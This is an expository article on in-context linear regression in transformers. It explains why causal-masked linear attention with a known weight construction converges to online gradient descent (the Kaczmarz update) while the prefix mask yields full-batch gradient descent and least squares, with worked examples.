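# Causal masking and in-context regression: online gradient descent in place of the least-squares solution

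## In-context regression and the attention masks compared

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can solve a linear regression problem from examples in its input. With one hand-built set of weights, it approaches the least-squares solution layer by layer if the examples can all attend to one another. If each example can attend only to itself and earlier examples, as in most language models, the same weights carry out online gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to reach the least-squares solution even with unlimited examples. Both results come from *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023), a Google Research paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

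### Learning a regression from the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to infer a task from examples in its input and apply it to a new case, without any change to its parameters. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from translation. After *maison → house* and *chat → cat*, a language model such as GPT-3 can complete *chien →* with *dog*.

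Translation is a poor test for theory because a language model has already been trained on both languages, so it is hard to tell how much of the answer comes from the two examples, and no formula gives the best answer that two examples allow. Garg and colleagues therefore trained transformers from scratch on made-up functions, above all linear ones. Each prompt has its own random weight vector, which the model has to infer from the examples, and least squares gives the lowest error that any method could achieve. Their network was a causal transformer of the GPT-2 type, and after training its error came close to that of least squares. The theorem of Ding and colleagues therefore applies to particular weights rather than to every causal transformer, and how far it reaches beyond those weights is the main point in dispute.

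A prompt holds *n* in-context examples, each an input vector $\mathbf x_i$ with *d* entries and a label $y_i = \mathbf w\mathbf x_i$. The row vector $\mathbf w$ is the same throughout the prompt and unknown to the model. Some studies add random noise to the labels. The prompt ends with the query, an input $\mathbf x_{query}$ whose label the model must predict. Garg and colleagues gave inputs and labels separate, alternating positions in the sequence. Most theoretical work instead stacks each pair into a single vector $(\mathbf x_i, y_i)$, so that each example takes up one position, and writes the query as $(\mathbf x_{query}, 0)$, with a zero in place of the missing label.

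The squared loss measures how badly a candidate weight vector fits the examples:

$$L(\mathbf w)=\frac{(y_1-\mathbf w\mathbf x_1)^2+\dots+(y_n-\mathbf w\mathbf x_n)^2}{2n} .$$

The least-squares solution $\mathbf w^*$ minimizes this loss. The gradient is zero there, so $\mathbf w^*\mathbf X\mathbf X^\top=\mathbf y\mathbf X^\top$, where the columns of $\mathbf X$ are the inputs and the row vector $\mathbf y$ contains the labels. If the inputs span all *d* dimensions, the solution is unique, and without noise it equals the true $\mathbf w$. With fewer examples than dimensions, many vectors fit perfectly. Garg and colleagues follow the usual convention of taking the shortest one, which is also the one gradient descent converges to when it starts at zero.

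Ding and colleagues call the least-squares solution optimal, which is right when the labels have no noise. When the labels are noisy, it is still the best fit to the examples, but an estimator that shrinks the weights a little, such as ridge regression, can predict new labels better on average.

### Full-batch and online gradient descent

Gradient descent finds the solution in steps, and each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the examples in every step:

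$$\mathbf w^{(l)}=\mathbf w^{(l-1)}+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-\mathbf w^{(l-1)}\mathbf x_i\bigr)\mathbf x_i^\top .$$

The bracketed term is the current error on example *i*, and η is the step size. The method can go over the same examples any number of times, and it converges to the least-squares solution if η is small enough.

Online gradient descent takes the examples one at a time, in order, with one step on each:

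$$\mathbf w_{j+1}=\mathbf w_j+\eta\,\bigl(y_{j+1}-\mathbf w_j\mathbf x_{j+1}\bigr)\mathbf x_{j+1}^\top .$$

Here the index *j* counts examples, whereas *l* counted passes over the whole set. Each step uses one example, and the method does not return to it.

Two examples show the difference. Let the input (1, 0) have the label 1 and the input (1, 1) the label 2. The weight vector (1, 1) fits both, so it is the least-squares solution. Online gradient descent with a step size of 1/2 starts at (0, 0), moves to (0.5, 0) after the first example and finishes at (1.25, 0.75) after the second. It then predicts the second label exactly but gives 1.25 for the first, and has no examples left to correct the error. Full-batch gradient descent with the same step size goes from (0, 0) to (0.75, 0.5), then to about (1, 0.69), and keeps approaching (1, 1) with further steps. The order of the examples also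 affects the result of online gradient descent, but not that of full-batch gradient descent. With these numbers, reversing the order happens to take online gradient descent to (1, 1) in its first step, and it stays there.

### Attention without the softmax

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in its input and updates all of them in every layer. The part of the layer that moves information between positions is self-attention. It multiplies each vector by three matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. (This "query" is a vector that every position has. Everywhere else in what follows, the query is the final input, whose label the model must predict.) To update position *j*, the layer takes the inner product of *j*'s query with the key of each position *i*, and this score determines how much of *i*'s value goes into the update. A standard layer first passes the scores through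 the softmax function, which makes them positive and rescales them to sum to one. Linear self-attention omits that operation:

$$\mathbf z_j\leftarrow\mathbf z_j+\mathbf P\mathbf V\sum_{i}\mathbf z_i\,\bigl(\mathbf z_i^\top\mathbf K^\top\mathbf Q\,\mathbf z_j\bigr).$$

**K**, **Q** and **V** are the key, query and value matrices, and **P** projects the result back into the running vector. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023) describes the change as replacing the softmax with a plain average, which means dividing by *n*. Ding and colleagues include that division in **P**.

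Theorists like attention without the softmax because it uses only sums and products, as does a gradient step for regression. In a full-batch step, example *i* changes the prediction for another input $\mathbf x_j$ by its error times the inner product $\mathbf x_i^\top\mathbf x_j$, the same form as a term in the attention sum. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) used this match to choose matrices that make one layer act as one gradient step. They describe removing the softmax as their only departure from the standard attention layer.

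There is also some evidence that the simplification is fair. In *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023) point out that on linear regression it takes two softmax heads to match one linear head (a head is one copy of the attention mechanism within a layer). In their three-layer comparison, the loss fell much faster with linear attention. They also found that small linear transformers reproduce several oddities in the training of full-sized ones, such as the optimiser Adam beating plain stochastic gradient descent and the noise in the gradients having heavy tails. *Context Collapse* (2026) still justifies linear attention on much the same grounds.

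This evidence is about how training proceeds, so it does not establish that a deep softmax transformer reaches the same answer as a linear one. Ahn, Yun and colleagues also did not apply a causal mask, so their comparison does not cover the causal case.

### The causal mask and the prefix mask

A mask determines which positions may attend to which. For three examples and one query it is a table with four rows and four columns. The row stands for the position that the layer is updating, the column for the position it draws on, and 1 means that the connection exists. These are the two masks that Ding and colleagues compare:

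$$
\text{causal:}\;\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}
\qquad\qquad
\text{prefix:}\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

Under the causal mask, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The prefix mask lets all the in-context examples attend to each other, and attention remains causal for the positions after them. In a softmax layer, the mask adds minus infinity to the forbidden scores, which makes their weights zero. A linear layer has no exponential to turn minus infinity into zero, so it leaves the forbidden terms out of the sum.

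The 0 in the bottom right corner is specific to regression. An ordinary language model, causal or prefix, has a 1 there because each token may attend to itself. Ding and colleagues remove this connection because the query has no real label. If the query attended to itself, then with their weights it would count as one more example with label zero, and each further layer would pull the prediction back towards zero.

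The tables differ in only three entries, all above the diagonal (with 40 examples, 780 would differ). The bottom rows are identical because the query attends to every example under either mask. The mask does change what information the examples contain when the query attends to them. Under the prefix mask, example 1 has already taken in information from examples 2 and 3, which it never does under the causal mask. This affects the query only from the second layer on, because in the first layer it attends to the raw examples under both masks.

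### Which language models use which mask

The original 2017 transformer had an encoder, in which every position attends to every other, and a causal decoder that generates text. Later models often kept only one of these, as BERT did with the encoder and the GPT family with the decoder. A decoder with a prefix mask uses both kinds of attention in a single stack. It processes the prompt with full attention, as an encoder does, and then generates the answer causally.

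*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention variants, calls causal attention the dominant paradigm for large language models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes its triangular mask as standard in GPT-type decoders. Prefix masks have been less widely used. Ding and colleagues (2023) trace them to Google's work on the T5 models. They report that PaLM 2 included prefix training in a mixture of objectives, while the GPT family and the image-and-text model Flamingo used causal masks.

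*The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) points out that recent architectures increasingly combine attention with recurrent and state-space layers, which also carry information along the sequence. In these hybrids, the attention mask alone does not determine which positions influence which.

The usual reason for the causal mask is that a model generates text from left to right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that future tokens do not exist yet at generation time, and that the mask imitates this condition during training. This reason is weak for in-context examples, since the whole prompt is available before generation starts. The practical advantages are more persuasive. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change under a causal mask, so a system can store and reuse them as the text grows. A prefix mask also allows this while the model generates its answer, but adding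 an example to the prompt changes the vectors of all the earlier examples, so the system has to process the prompt again. Training is also more efficient with a causal mask, because the model can train on every position of a sequence in one pass. Garg and colleagues did this by scoring the prediction for each successive example. With a prefix mask, the examples have already attended to one another's labels, so the model can train only on what comes after them.

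### "Masked" attention that is not causal

Some of the regression literature uses "masked" in another sense. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) builds a transformer with "masked linear self-attention". The mask only removes the query's vector, which has an empty label, from the keys and values of every position. Hagiwara needs it because the first layer computes the mean of the example inputs, which the query would distort. The examples still attend to each other in both directions. With one query, the resulting table has four rows of 1 1 1 0, the same as the prefix table above. *Not All Attention Is Equal*, by contrast, uses the phrase "causal (masked) attention", as if the two words meant the same. A reader who applied that usage to Hagiwara's model, which computes least squares almost exactly, would mistake it for a causal model and so for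 a counterexample to Ding and colleagues.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues introduced the same mask much earlier, in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), to reflect that the prompt lacks one label. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) adopted their mask. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), all positions also attend only to the labelled examples.

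Von Oswald and colleagues exclude the query from the keys and values, and add that one can drop the exclusion in practice if the initial weight vector is close to zero. Ding and colleagues are therefore not quite fair when they remark in a footnote that von Oswald and colleagues had not considered the problem of the empty label. Dropping the exclusion works for a single layer, because the label slot then holds a zero and contributes nothing. After the first layer, however, the slot contains the negative of the running prediction, so the exclusion matters in a deep stack.

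## What the layers compute under each mask

### The weights and the residual

Every position's vector has an input part and a label slot. With the weights that Ding and colleagues study, the input part stays the same from the first layer to the last, and the layers change only the slot. von Oswald and colleagues designed these weights for a single layer, and Ding's group puts the same matrices into every layer of a stack:

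$$
\mathbf K=\mathbf Q=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf I&\mathbf 0\\ \mathbf 0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\mathbf V=\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf 0&\mathbf 0\\ \mathbf w^{(0)}&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\mathbf P=\frac{\eta}{n}\,\mathbf I .
$$

The row vector $\mathbf w^{(0)}$ is the starting point of gradient descent. Setting it to zero keeps the formulas short, and it is zero in what follows unless stated otherwise. **K** and **Q** delete the label slot, so the score between positions *i* and *j* is the inner product of their inputs, $\mathbf x_i^\top\mathbf x_j$. **V** deletes the input part and reverses the sign of the slot, and **P** multiplies the result by η/n. Write $\delta_j$ for the number in the slot at position *j*. One layer then performs

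$$\delta_j\leftarrow\delta_j-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i\delta_i\,\mathbf x_i^\top\mathbf x_j ,$$

where the sum runs over the positions that the mask allows.

The slot initially holds the label $y_j$, which is also the error when the weights are zero. In later layers it holds the label minus the current prediction for $\mathbf x_j$, so $\delta_j$ is called the residual. von Oswald and colleagues call the same number a "transformed target", because subtracting from each label what a gradient step would have added to the prediction gives the same loss as updating the weights. Ding and colleagues find this unnatural, since labels normally stay fixed, and consider the extension to several layers unclear in the original paper. Reading the slot as a residual makes that extension easy. If $\mathbf w^{(0)}$ is not zero, the slot holds $y_j-(\mathbf w^{(l)}-\mathbf w^{(0)})\mathbf x_j$ after *l* layers,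 and **V** subtracts the missing $\mathbf w^{(0)}\mathbf x_j$ each time a layer reads the slot.

The query has no label to subtract the prediction from, so its slot ends up holding the negative of the prediction, and flipping the sign at the end gives the answer.

Other matrices can produce the same output. The output depends only on the products $\mathbf K^\top\mathbf Q$ and $\mathbf P\mathbf V$, and doubling the first while halving the second leaves it unchanged. Anyone comparing a trained layer with this construction therefore has to compare these products after correcting for scale, as von Oswald and colleagues do.

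A prompt with three examples is enough to show how the masks differ. The true weight vector is (1, 2), the inputs are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) in that order, and the labels are 1, 3 and 2. The factor η/n is 1/2.

### Prefix mask: one weight vector for every position

Under the prefix mask, the sum at every position runs over all *n* examples. Proposition 1 of Ding and colleagues states that after *l* layers

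$$\delta_j^{(l)}=y_j-\mathbf w^{(l)}\mathbf x_j ,$$

where $\mathbf w^{(l)}$ is the result of *l* steps of full-batch gradient descent from zero. The proof is by induction. The formula holds before the first layer because $\mathbf w^{(0)}=0$. If it holds after layer *l* − 1, the next layer gives

$$
\delta_j^{(l)}=y_j-\Bigl[\mathbf w^{(l-1)}+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-\mathbf w^{(l-1)}\mathbf x_i\bigr)\mathbf x_i^\top\Bigr]\mathbf x_j ,
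$$

and the square bracket is exactly the full-batch update.

The bracket does not depend on *j* because every position sums over the same examples. One weight vector $\mathbf w^{(l)}$ therefore accounts for all the residuals, and the query's slot holds $-\mathbf w^{(l)}\mathbf x_{query}$. The stack contains only this vector's errors on the examples and its prediction for the query, not the vector itself.

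Ahn and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for preconditioned gradient descent. They replace the step size in layer *l* with a matrix $\mathbf A_l$, which rescales the gradient by a different amount in each direction. They show that *L* layers take *L* gradient steps with those matrices. Plain gradient descent is the special case in which every $\mathbf A_l$ is a multiple of the identity.

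Where the stack ends up is then a standard question about gradient descent, which Proposition 3 of Ding and colleagues answers. The least-squares solution satisfies $\mathbf y\mathbf X^\top=\mathbf w^*\mathbf X\mathbf X^\top$. Substituting this into the update gives

$$\mathbf w^{(l)}-\mathbf w^*=\bigl(\mathbf w^{(l-1)}-\mathbf w^*\bigr)\Bigl(\mathbf I-\frac{\eta}{n}\mathbf X\mathbf X^\top\Bigr).$$

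Each layer multiplies the error along an eigenvector of $\mathbf X\mathbf X^\top$ by 1 − ηλ/n, where λ is the eigenvalue. The error therefore falls exponentially with depth, which numerical analysts call linear convergence. Directions in which the inputs vary little have a small λ and need many layers. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, some eigenvalues are zero and the weights never move in the corresponding directions, which is why gradient descent from zero finds the shortest weight vector that fits the examples.

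The step size has an upper limit, which the proposition does not mention. The factor 1 − ηλ/n has to lie between −1 and 1 for the largest eigenvalue λ, so ηλ/n must stay below 2. In their experiments with this construction, Ding and colleagues tried six values of η from 0.1 to 3.2 and chose 1.6, which converged fastest without diverging.

For the three examples, $\mathbf X\mathbf X^\top$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1, and the factors are −1/2 and 1/2, so each layer halves the length of the error. The weight vector goes from (0, 0) to (2, 2.5), then to (0.75, 1.5) and (1.25, 2.125), on alternating sides of the solution (1, 2). After ten layers it is about 0.002 away.

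### The query's connection to itself

These results depend on removing the query's connection to itself. With the connection in place, each layer would also count the slot's own value:

$$\delta_{query}\leftarrow\Bigl(1-\frac{\eta}{n}\|\mathbf x_{query}\|^2\Bigr)\delta_{query}-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,\mathbf x_i^\top\mathbf x_{query}.$$

When the labels have no noise, the examples' residuals go to zero as layers are added, and so does the sum. Only the first term remains, and it shrinks by a constant factor in every layer for the usual small step sizes. The prediction therefore converges to zero, whatever the examples are.

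The correct label for the query (1, 0) is 1. Without the connection, the prefix stack predicts 2, 0.75 and 1.25 after one, two and three layers, and approaches 1 with more layers. With the connection, it predicts 2, −0.25 and 0.375, and approaches 0.

The error is different if the examples can also attend to the query. The query then counts as a full fourth example with the label 0, and the stack solves the regression for all four. The solution is (0.6, 2.2), so the prediction for the query converges to 0.6.

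### Causal mask: a weight vector for each position

Under the causal mask, the sum at position *j* stops at *j*. The induction for the prefix mask no longer works, because different positions sum over different examples and no single weight vector can account for all the residuals. Ding and colleagues give each position its own vector $\mathbf w_j$, starting from zero, with the update

$$\mathbf w_j\leftarrow\mathbf w_j+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i\le j}\bigl(y_i-\mathbf w_i\mathbf x_i\bigr)\mathbf x_i^\top .$$

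Their Proposition 2 states that after *l* layers the residual at position *j* is $y_j-\mathbf w_j^{(l)}\mathbf x_j$, where $\mathbf w_j^{(l)}$ is the weight vector after *l* such updates. The query attends to all *n* examples, so its prediction uses the last example's weight vector, $\mathbf w_n^{(l)}$.

The formula has the form of full-batch gradient descent on the first *j* examples, except that the weight vector inside the sum has the index *i* instead of *j*. To take a correct gradient step, position *j* would need the errors that its own weights make on examples 1 to *j*. But the slot of example *i* contains the error that $\mathbf w_i$ makes, and $\mathbf w_i$ is computed from fewer examples.

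The difference is already visible in the second layer of the small problem. After one layer, the third position has the weight vector (2, 2.5), which predicts 2 for the first example. The correct label is 1, so a proper gradient step on this example would lower the first weight. But the first example's slot contains +0.5, because the weight vector at that position is (0.5, 0), which predicts too little. The example therefore pushes the third position's first weight up instead. Ding and colleagues describe this as a bias in the early positions that carries over to later ones.

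von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) met the same difficulty with time series in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They built a causal linear layer that predicts each observation from the one before it. At every position, a single layer takes a correct full-batch gradient step on the data up to that position. Stacking such layers gives what they call an "unconventional biased algorithm", and they refer to Ding's paper for the analysis. They also describe a different multi-layer construction without the bias. They expect the biased algorithm to be slower than the same number of gradient steps. This understates the problem, because the causal stack generally approaches a different answer, which adding layers would not fix.

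### The triangular system

To find that answer, Ding and colleagues write each weight vector as a combination of the inputs seen so far. In the update above, example *i* adds a multiple of $\mathbf x_i^\top$ to $\mathbf w_j$, and that multiple is η/n times the residual at position *i*. It does not depend on *j*. Every later position therefore gives example *i* the same coefficient $a_i$, and

$$\mathbf w_j=a_1\mathbf x_1^\top+a_2\mathbf x_2^\top+\dots+a_j\mathbf x_j^\top .$$

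Each vector is the previous one plus a multiple of the current input (for example, $\mathbf w_3$ is $\mathbf w_2$ plus a multiple of the third input), so there are only *n* numbers to track.

The coefficients stop changing when every residual is zero. This gives one equation per position:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(a_1\mathbf x_1^\top)\,\mathbf x_1&=y_1\\
(a_1\mathbf x_1^\top+a_2\mathbf x_2^\top)\,\mathbf x_2&=y_2\\
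&\;\;\vdots\\
(a_1\mathbf x_1^\top+\dots+a_n\mathbf x_n^\top)\,\mathbf x_n&=y_n .
\end{aligned}
$$

Multiplied out and put in matrix form, this is **y** = **aT**, where **T** contains the inner products $\mathbf x_i^\top\mathbf x_j$ on and above the diagonal and zeros below it. (Column *j* of **T** belongs to position *j*, whereas the mask tables in the previous section gave each position a row.) Each equation brings in one new unknown, so one can solve the system from the top down. For the three examples,

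$$
\mathbf T=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&2&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf a^*=(1,1,1),
$$

and the query's weight vector approaches (1, 0) + (1, 1) + (0, 1) = (2, 2). The least-squares solution is (1, 2).

The prefix stack's weight vector is also a combination of the inputs, and its coefficients follow the same update with the full table of inner products, $\mathbf X^\top\mathbf X$, in place of **T**. The causal mask turns this table into **T** by setting the entries below the diagonal to zero. When there are more examples than dimensions, the full table has rank at most *d*, so the coefficients can bring every residual to zero only if some linear function fits all the labels. With noisy labels there is usually no such function, and the prefix stack converges to the least-squares solution. The triangular system has a solution for any labels, provided that no input is the zero vector, so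 each causal position ends up fitting its own label exactly, including the noise.

According to Proposition 4 of Ding and colleagues, the coefficients converge to this solution at a linear rate:

$$\mathbf a^{(l)}-\mathbf a^*=\bigl(\mathbf a^{(l-1)}-\mathbf a^*\bigr)\Bigl(\mathbf I-\frac{\eta}{n}\mathbf T\Bigr).$$

The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, which here are the squared lengths of the inputs. The stack therefore converges whenever η/n times the largest squared length is below 2. This condition is easier to meet than the one for the prefix mask, because the largest eigenvalue of $\mathbf X\mathbf X^\top$ is at least the largest squared length. With η/n = 0.8, the causal stack would still converge on the three examples, but the prefix stack would diverge.

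The difference grows with prompt length because η/n is fixed inside **P**, regardless of the number of examples. Adding examples raises the eigenvalues of $\mathbf X\mathbf X^\top$, so a prefix stack tuned for 40 examples can diverge on 400. The causal condition depends only on the norms of individual inputs.

The linear rate of the causal stack needs a qualification. The matrix **T** is not symmetric, so the error can grow for some layers before the exponential decline takes over. In the example, the query's weight vector after *l* layers is exactly

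$$\Bigl(2,\;2-\frac{l-2}{2^{\,l}}\Bigr).$$

It reaches its limit (2, 2) at the second layer, moves to (2, 1.875) at the third, stays there at the fourth, and then slowly returns toward the limit.

### From one fixed point to the next

The limits at successive positions are related in a simple way. Let $\mathbf w_j^*$ be the fixed point at position *j*, the value that the layers approach there. Because the vectors are nested, the next fixed point is $\mathbf w_j^*+a_{j+1}^*\mathbf x_{j+1}^\top$. The equation for $y_{j+1}$ determines the coefficient: $a_{j+1}^*$ times the squared length of $\mathbf x_{j+1}$ must equal the error that $\mathbf w_j^*$ makes on the new example. Hence

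$$
\mathbf w_{j+1}^*=\mathbf w_j^*+\frac{1}{\|\mathbf x_{j+1}\|^2}\bigl(y_{j+1}-\mathbf w_j^*\mathbf x_{j+1}\bigr)\mathbf x_{j+1}^\top .
$$

This is online gradient descent with step size $1/\|\mathbf x_{j+1}\|^2$, as stated in Proposition 5 of Ding and colleagues. Each step makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the new example exactly. In numerical linear algebra, this is called the Kaczmarz update. The layers' own step size η affects whether and how fast the stack converges to the fixed points, but not where they are.

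As layers are added, the vector at each position approaches that position's fixed point. Online gradient descent describes how the fixed points change from one position to the next. The table shows both sequences for the three examples. Each column approaches its last entry from top to bottom, and the causal entries in the last row, read from left to right, are the steps of online gradient descent.

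| Layer | Prefix, all positions | Causal, position 1 | Causal, position 2 | Causal, position 3 and query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (2, 2.5) | (0.5, 0) | (2, 1.5) | (2, 2.5) |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | (0.75, 0) | (2, 1.25) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | (1.25, 2.125) | (0.875, 0) | (2, 1.125) | (2, 1.875) |
| Limit | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |

One can check the last row without reference to attention. The first example moves the weight vector from (0, 0) to (1, 0). This vector predicts 1 for the second input, (1, 1), whose label is 3. The error of 2 divided by the input's squared length of 2 is 1, so the update adds 1 times the input and gives (2, 1). The prediction for the third example is then off by 1, and correcting it gives (2, 2).

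In general, therefore, no layer of a causal transformer with these weights takes an online step, and the online result appears only in the limit of many layers. The exception is when all inputs have the same length and η/n equals one over their squared length. The triangular matrix $\mathbf I-\frac{\eta}{n}\mathbf T$ then has a zero diagonal, so its *n*th power is zero. The first position reaches its fixed point after one layer, the second after two, and so on, so the stack completes the online computation in *n* layers.

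### What one layer can show

After one layer, the query's weight vector is (2, 2.5) under both masks, because the query has attended only to the raw examples so far. The two masks would still give equal vectors with different matrices or with the softmax restored.

Much of the theory of in-context regression concerns a single layer and so does not distinguish between the masks. Ahn and colleagues, for instance, prove that for one linear layer and Gaussian inputs, weights that take one preconditioned gradient step achieve the lowest possible loss. Their proof does not involve a causal mask, but the result also holds with a causal mask because the loss counts only the prediction for the query. The masks can give different results only with at least two layers. In the example, two layers give (0.75, 1.5) under one mask and (2, 2) under the other.

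### Error on the examples and error on the query

A causal stack can fit every example in the prompt and still answer the query wrongly. At its fixed point, each position fits its own label with its own weight vector, but the query uses only the last of these vectors. In the three-example prompt, position 1 has input (1, 0) and correctly predicts its label, 1, with the weight vector (1, 0). A query with the same input uses the weight vector (2, 2), so it gets the prediction 2 instead of 1.

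The model with smaller residuals on the examples can even have a less accurate weight vector for the query. After three layers, the residuals are −0.25, −0.375 and −0.125 under the prefix mask, and 0.125, −0.125 and 0.125 under the causal mask. The causal stack has the smaller residuals, but its weight vector for the query, (2, 1.875), is about 1.01 away from the true one, compared with 0.28 for the prefix stack.

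Noise would make the comparison more misleading. The prefix stack keeps some error on noisy examples, as least squares should, while the causal stack reduces the error on each one to zero.

Ding and colleagues checked the algebra by running the construction on larger problems. Each prompt had 40 examples with 16-dimensional inputs and noiseless labels, and they averaged the squared error over 64 random prompts with 200 separate queries each. The error on the examples fell at a linear rate under both masks. The query error fell at the same rate under the prefix mask, but under the causal mask it stayed above 0.1 however many layers they added. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 5.3 on these problems, so the causal stack had still learned most of the function.

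These example errors differ from the errors that Garg and colleagues measured when they trained their causal network. Their format puts inputs and labels at separate positions, so the network predicts each label before attending to it. In the stacked format, position *j* contains $y_j$ from the start, so the residual there corresponds to training error in ordinary machine learning, and the error on the query corresponds to test error.

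### The order of the examples

Because the prefix stack follows full-batch gradient descent, its prediction at every depth is the same regardless of the order of the examples in the prompt. The causal fixed point, however, depends on that order. Reversing the three examples gives (0, 2), then (0.5, 2.5) and finally (1, 2.5), whereas the original order ends at (2, 2).

The other four of the six orders end at the correct vector (1, 2). The two that fail have the input (1, 1) in the middle. A step on (1, 0) changes only the first weight and a step on (0, 1) changes only the second, so both weights are correct once these two examples have appeared in a row. If (1, 1) comes after them, the error is already zero and its step changes nothing. If (1, 1) comes between them, its step moves both weights by the same amount, including the one that was already correct, and the last example can correct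 only the other weight.

The query's weight vector always fits the last example exactly, but it isn't guaranteed to fit any earlier one. The stack's prediction is correct for (0, 1) in the original order and for (1, 0) in the reversed order.

This dependence on order is a property of the fixed points. It is absent after one layer, because the query's first step is the full-batch step, but it can appear from the second layer on.

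### Dividing by the position instead of by *n*

The causal update divides the sum at every position by *n*, although the sum at position *j* has only *j* terms. One might suspect that the poor result comes from this mismatch, which makes the early positions take very small steps. In an appendix, Ding and colleagues examine a version that divides by *j*:

$$\mathbf w_j\leftarrow\mathbf w_j+\frac{\eta}{j}\sum_{i\le j}\bigl(y_i-\mathbf w_i\mathbf x_i\bigr)\mathbf x_i^\top .$$

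This version is arguably closer to a real causal transformer, because softmax weights at position *j* add up to one over the *j* positions it attends to. But the weight vector inside the sum still has the index *i*, so the bias remains.

Proposition 7 gives the fixed points $\mathbf w_j^*=\frac1j\sum_{i\le j}a_i^*\mathbf x_i^\top$. The coefficients solve **y** = **aS**, where **S** is the matrix **T** with column *j* divided by *j*, so each position again fits its own label. (The printed proposition has 1/*i* in one place where its formula for the fixed points requires 1/*j*.)

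The new version needs more layers. Each layer multiplies its error by $\mathbf I-\eta\mathbf S$, and the diagonal of $\mathbf S$ falls from $\|\mathbf x_1\|^2$ at the first position to $\|\mathbf x_n\|^2/n$ at the last. The first position takes the full step $\eta$, so $\eta\|\mathbf x_1\|^2$ must stay below 2. If the inputs have equal length, the factor at the last position is therefore at least $1-2/n$ per layer. For 40 examples this bound is 0.95, so each layer reduces the error there by at most 5%.

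The version that divides by *n* has no such conflict, because one step size suits all positions if the inputs have similar lengths. In the experiment with η = 1.6, where the average squared length was about 5.3, its factor was typically near 0.8. With the same η, the new version would multiply the residual at the first position by about −7.5 in every layer. Ding and colleagues compare the two versions by condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. A high condition number means slow convergence, and they report that it is about *n*/2 times higher for **S** than for **T**, which would be 20 times higher with 40 examples.

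The fixed points themselves also improve more slowly as the prompt gets longer. According to Proposition 8, the step from one fixed point to the next starts by shrinking the old vector and then fits the new example:

$$
\tilde{\mathbf w}_j=\frac{j}{j+1}\,\mathbf w_j^*,\qquad
\mathbf w_{j+1}^*=\tilde{\mathbf w}_j+\frac{1}{\|\mathbf x_{j+1}\|^2}\bigl(y_{j+1}-\tilde{\mathbf w}_j\mathbf x_{j+1}\bigr)\mathbf x_{j+1}^\top .
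$$

With noiseless labels, the original version stays at the true weight vector once it reaches it, because the error on every further example is zero. The new version shrinks the true weight vector and then restores it only in the direction of the next input.

On a single short prompt, either version can do better. With the three examples in their original order, dividing by *j* gives about (1.17, 2), closer to the truth than the original version's (2, 2). With the inputs in the order (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), it gives about (0.67, 2), while the original version gives the true value, (1, 2), exactly. When Ding and colleagues computed the query error at the fixed points for prompts of up to 300 examples, the new version improved more slowly. The shrinking weakens as *j* grows, but the size of the fitting step does not decay in either version, so they regard neither as certain to reach the least-squares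 solution.

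## When online gradient descent fails to converge

With a constant step size, whether online gradient descent converges depends mainly on the labels. If one weight vector fits all of them exactly and the inputs are random draws that cover every direction, the causal fixed points converge to that vector as the prompt gets longer, and the error falls exponentially. If the labels are noisy, the fixed points keep moving and the prediction error levels off as more examples are added. In either case, with a suitable η, the stack converges to its fixed points as layers are added.

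### The Kaczmarz method and the normalised LMS filter

Stefan Kaczmarz published the online step in 1937 as a way to solve systems of linear equations. The solutions of a single equation form a hyperplane. His method moves the current estimate to the nearest point on that hyperplane, then repeats this for each of the other equations in turn. An in-context example is an equation of this kind, $\mathbf w\mathbf x=y$, with **w** as the unknown. Strohmer and Vershynin mention in *A randomized Kaczmarz algorithm with exponential convergence* that the first medical scanner used the method.

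Signal processing has the same formula under another name. An adaptive filter adjusts its weights while a signal arrives, and the least-mean-squares (LMS) filter does this by online gradient descent. Its normalised version divides the step by the squared length of the input:

$$\mathbf w_{j+1}=\mathbf w_j+\frac{\mu}{\|\mathbf x_{j+1}\|^2}\bigl(y_{j+1}-\mathbf w_j\mathbf x_{j+1}\bigr)\mathbf x_{j+1}^\top .$$

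With μ = 1 this is the Kaczmarz update, as *A New Approach to Adaptive Signal Processing* (2015) points out. Kaczmarz's method cycles through the same equations repeatedly, whereas the filter receives a new equation each time. Like the filter, the causal fixed points use each example once, so theorems that rely on repeated passes over the same equations do not apply to them. One such theorem, in *A Stochastic Kaczmarz Algorithm for Network Tomography* (2012), is that cycling through a noiseless system converges for any constant μ between 0 and 2.

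Results about random order are more useful here. Strohmer and Vershynin pick each equation at random, with probability proportional to the squared length of its input. They prove that if the system is solvable, each step multiplies the expected squared distance to the solution by at most 1 − 1/*R*. Here *R* is the total squared length of the inputs divided by the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbf X\mathbf X^\top$. It equals *d* when the inputs cover all directions evenly and is larger otherwise. The bound does not depend on the number of equations, so one can think of the examples in a prompt as random draws from an endless list.

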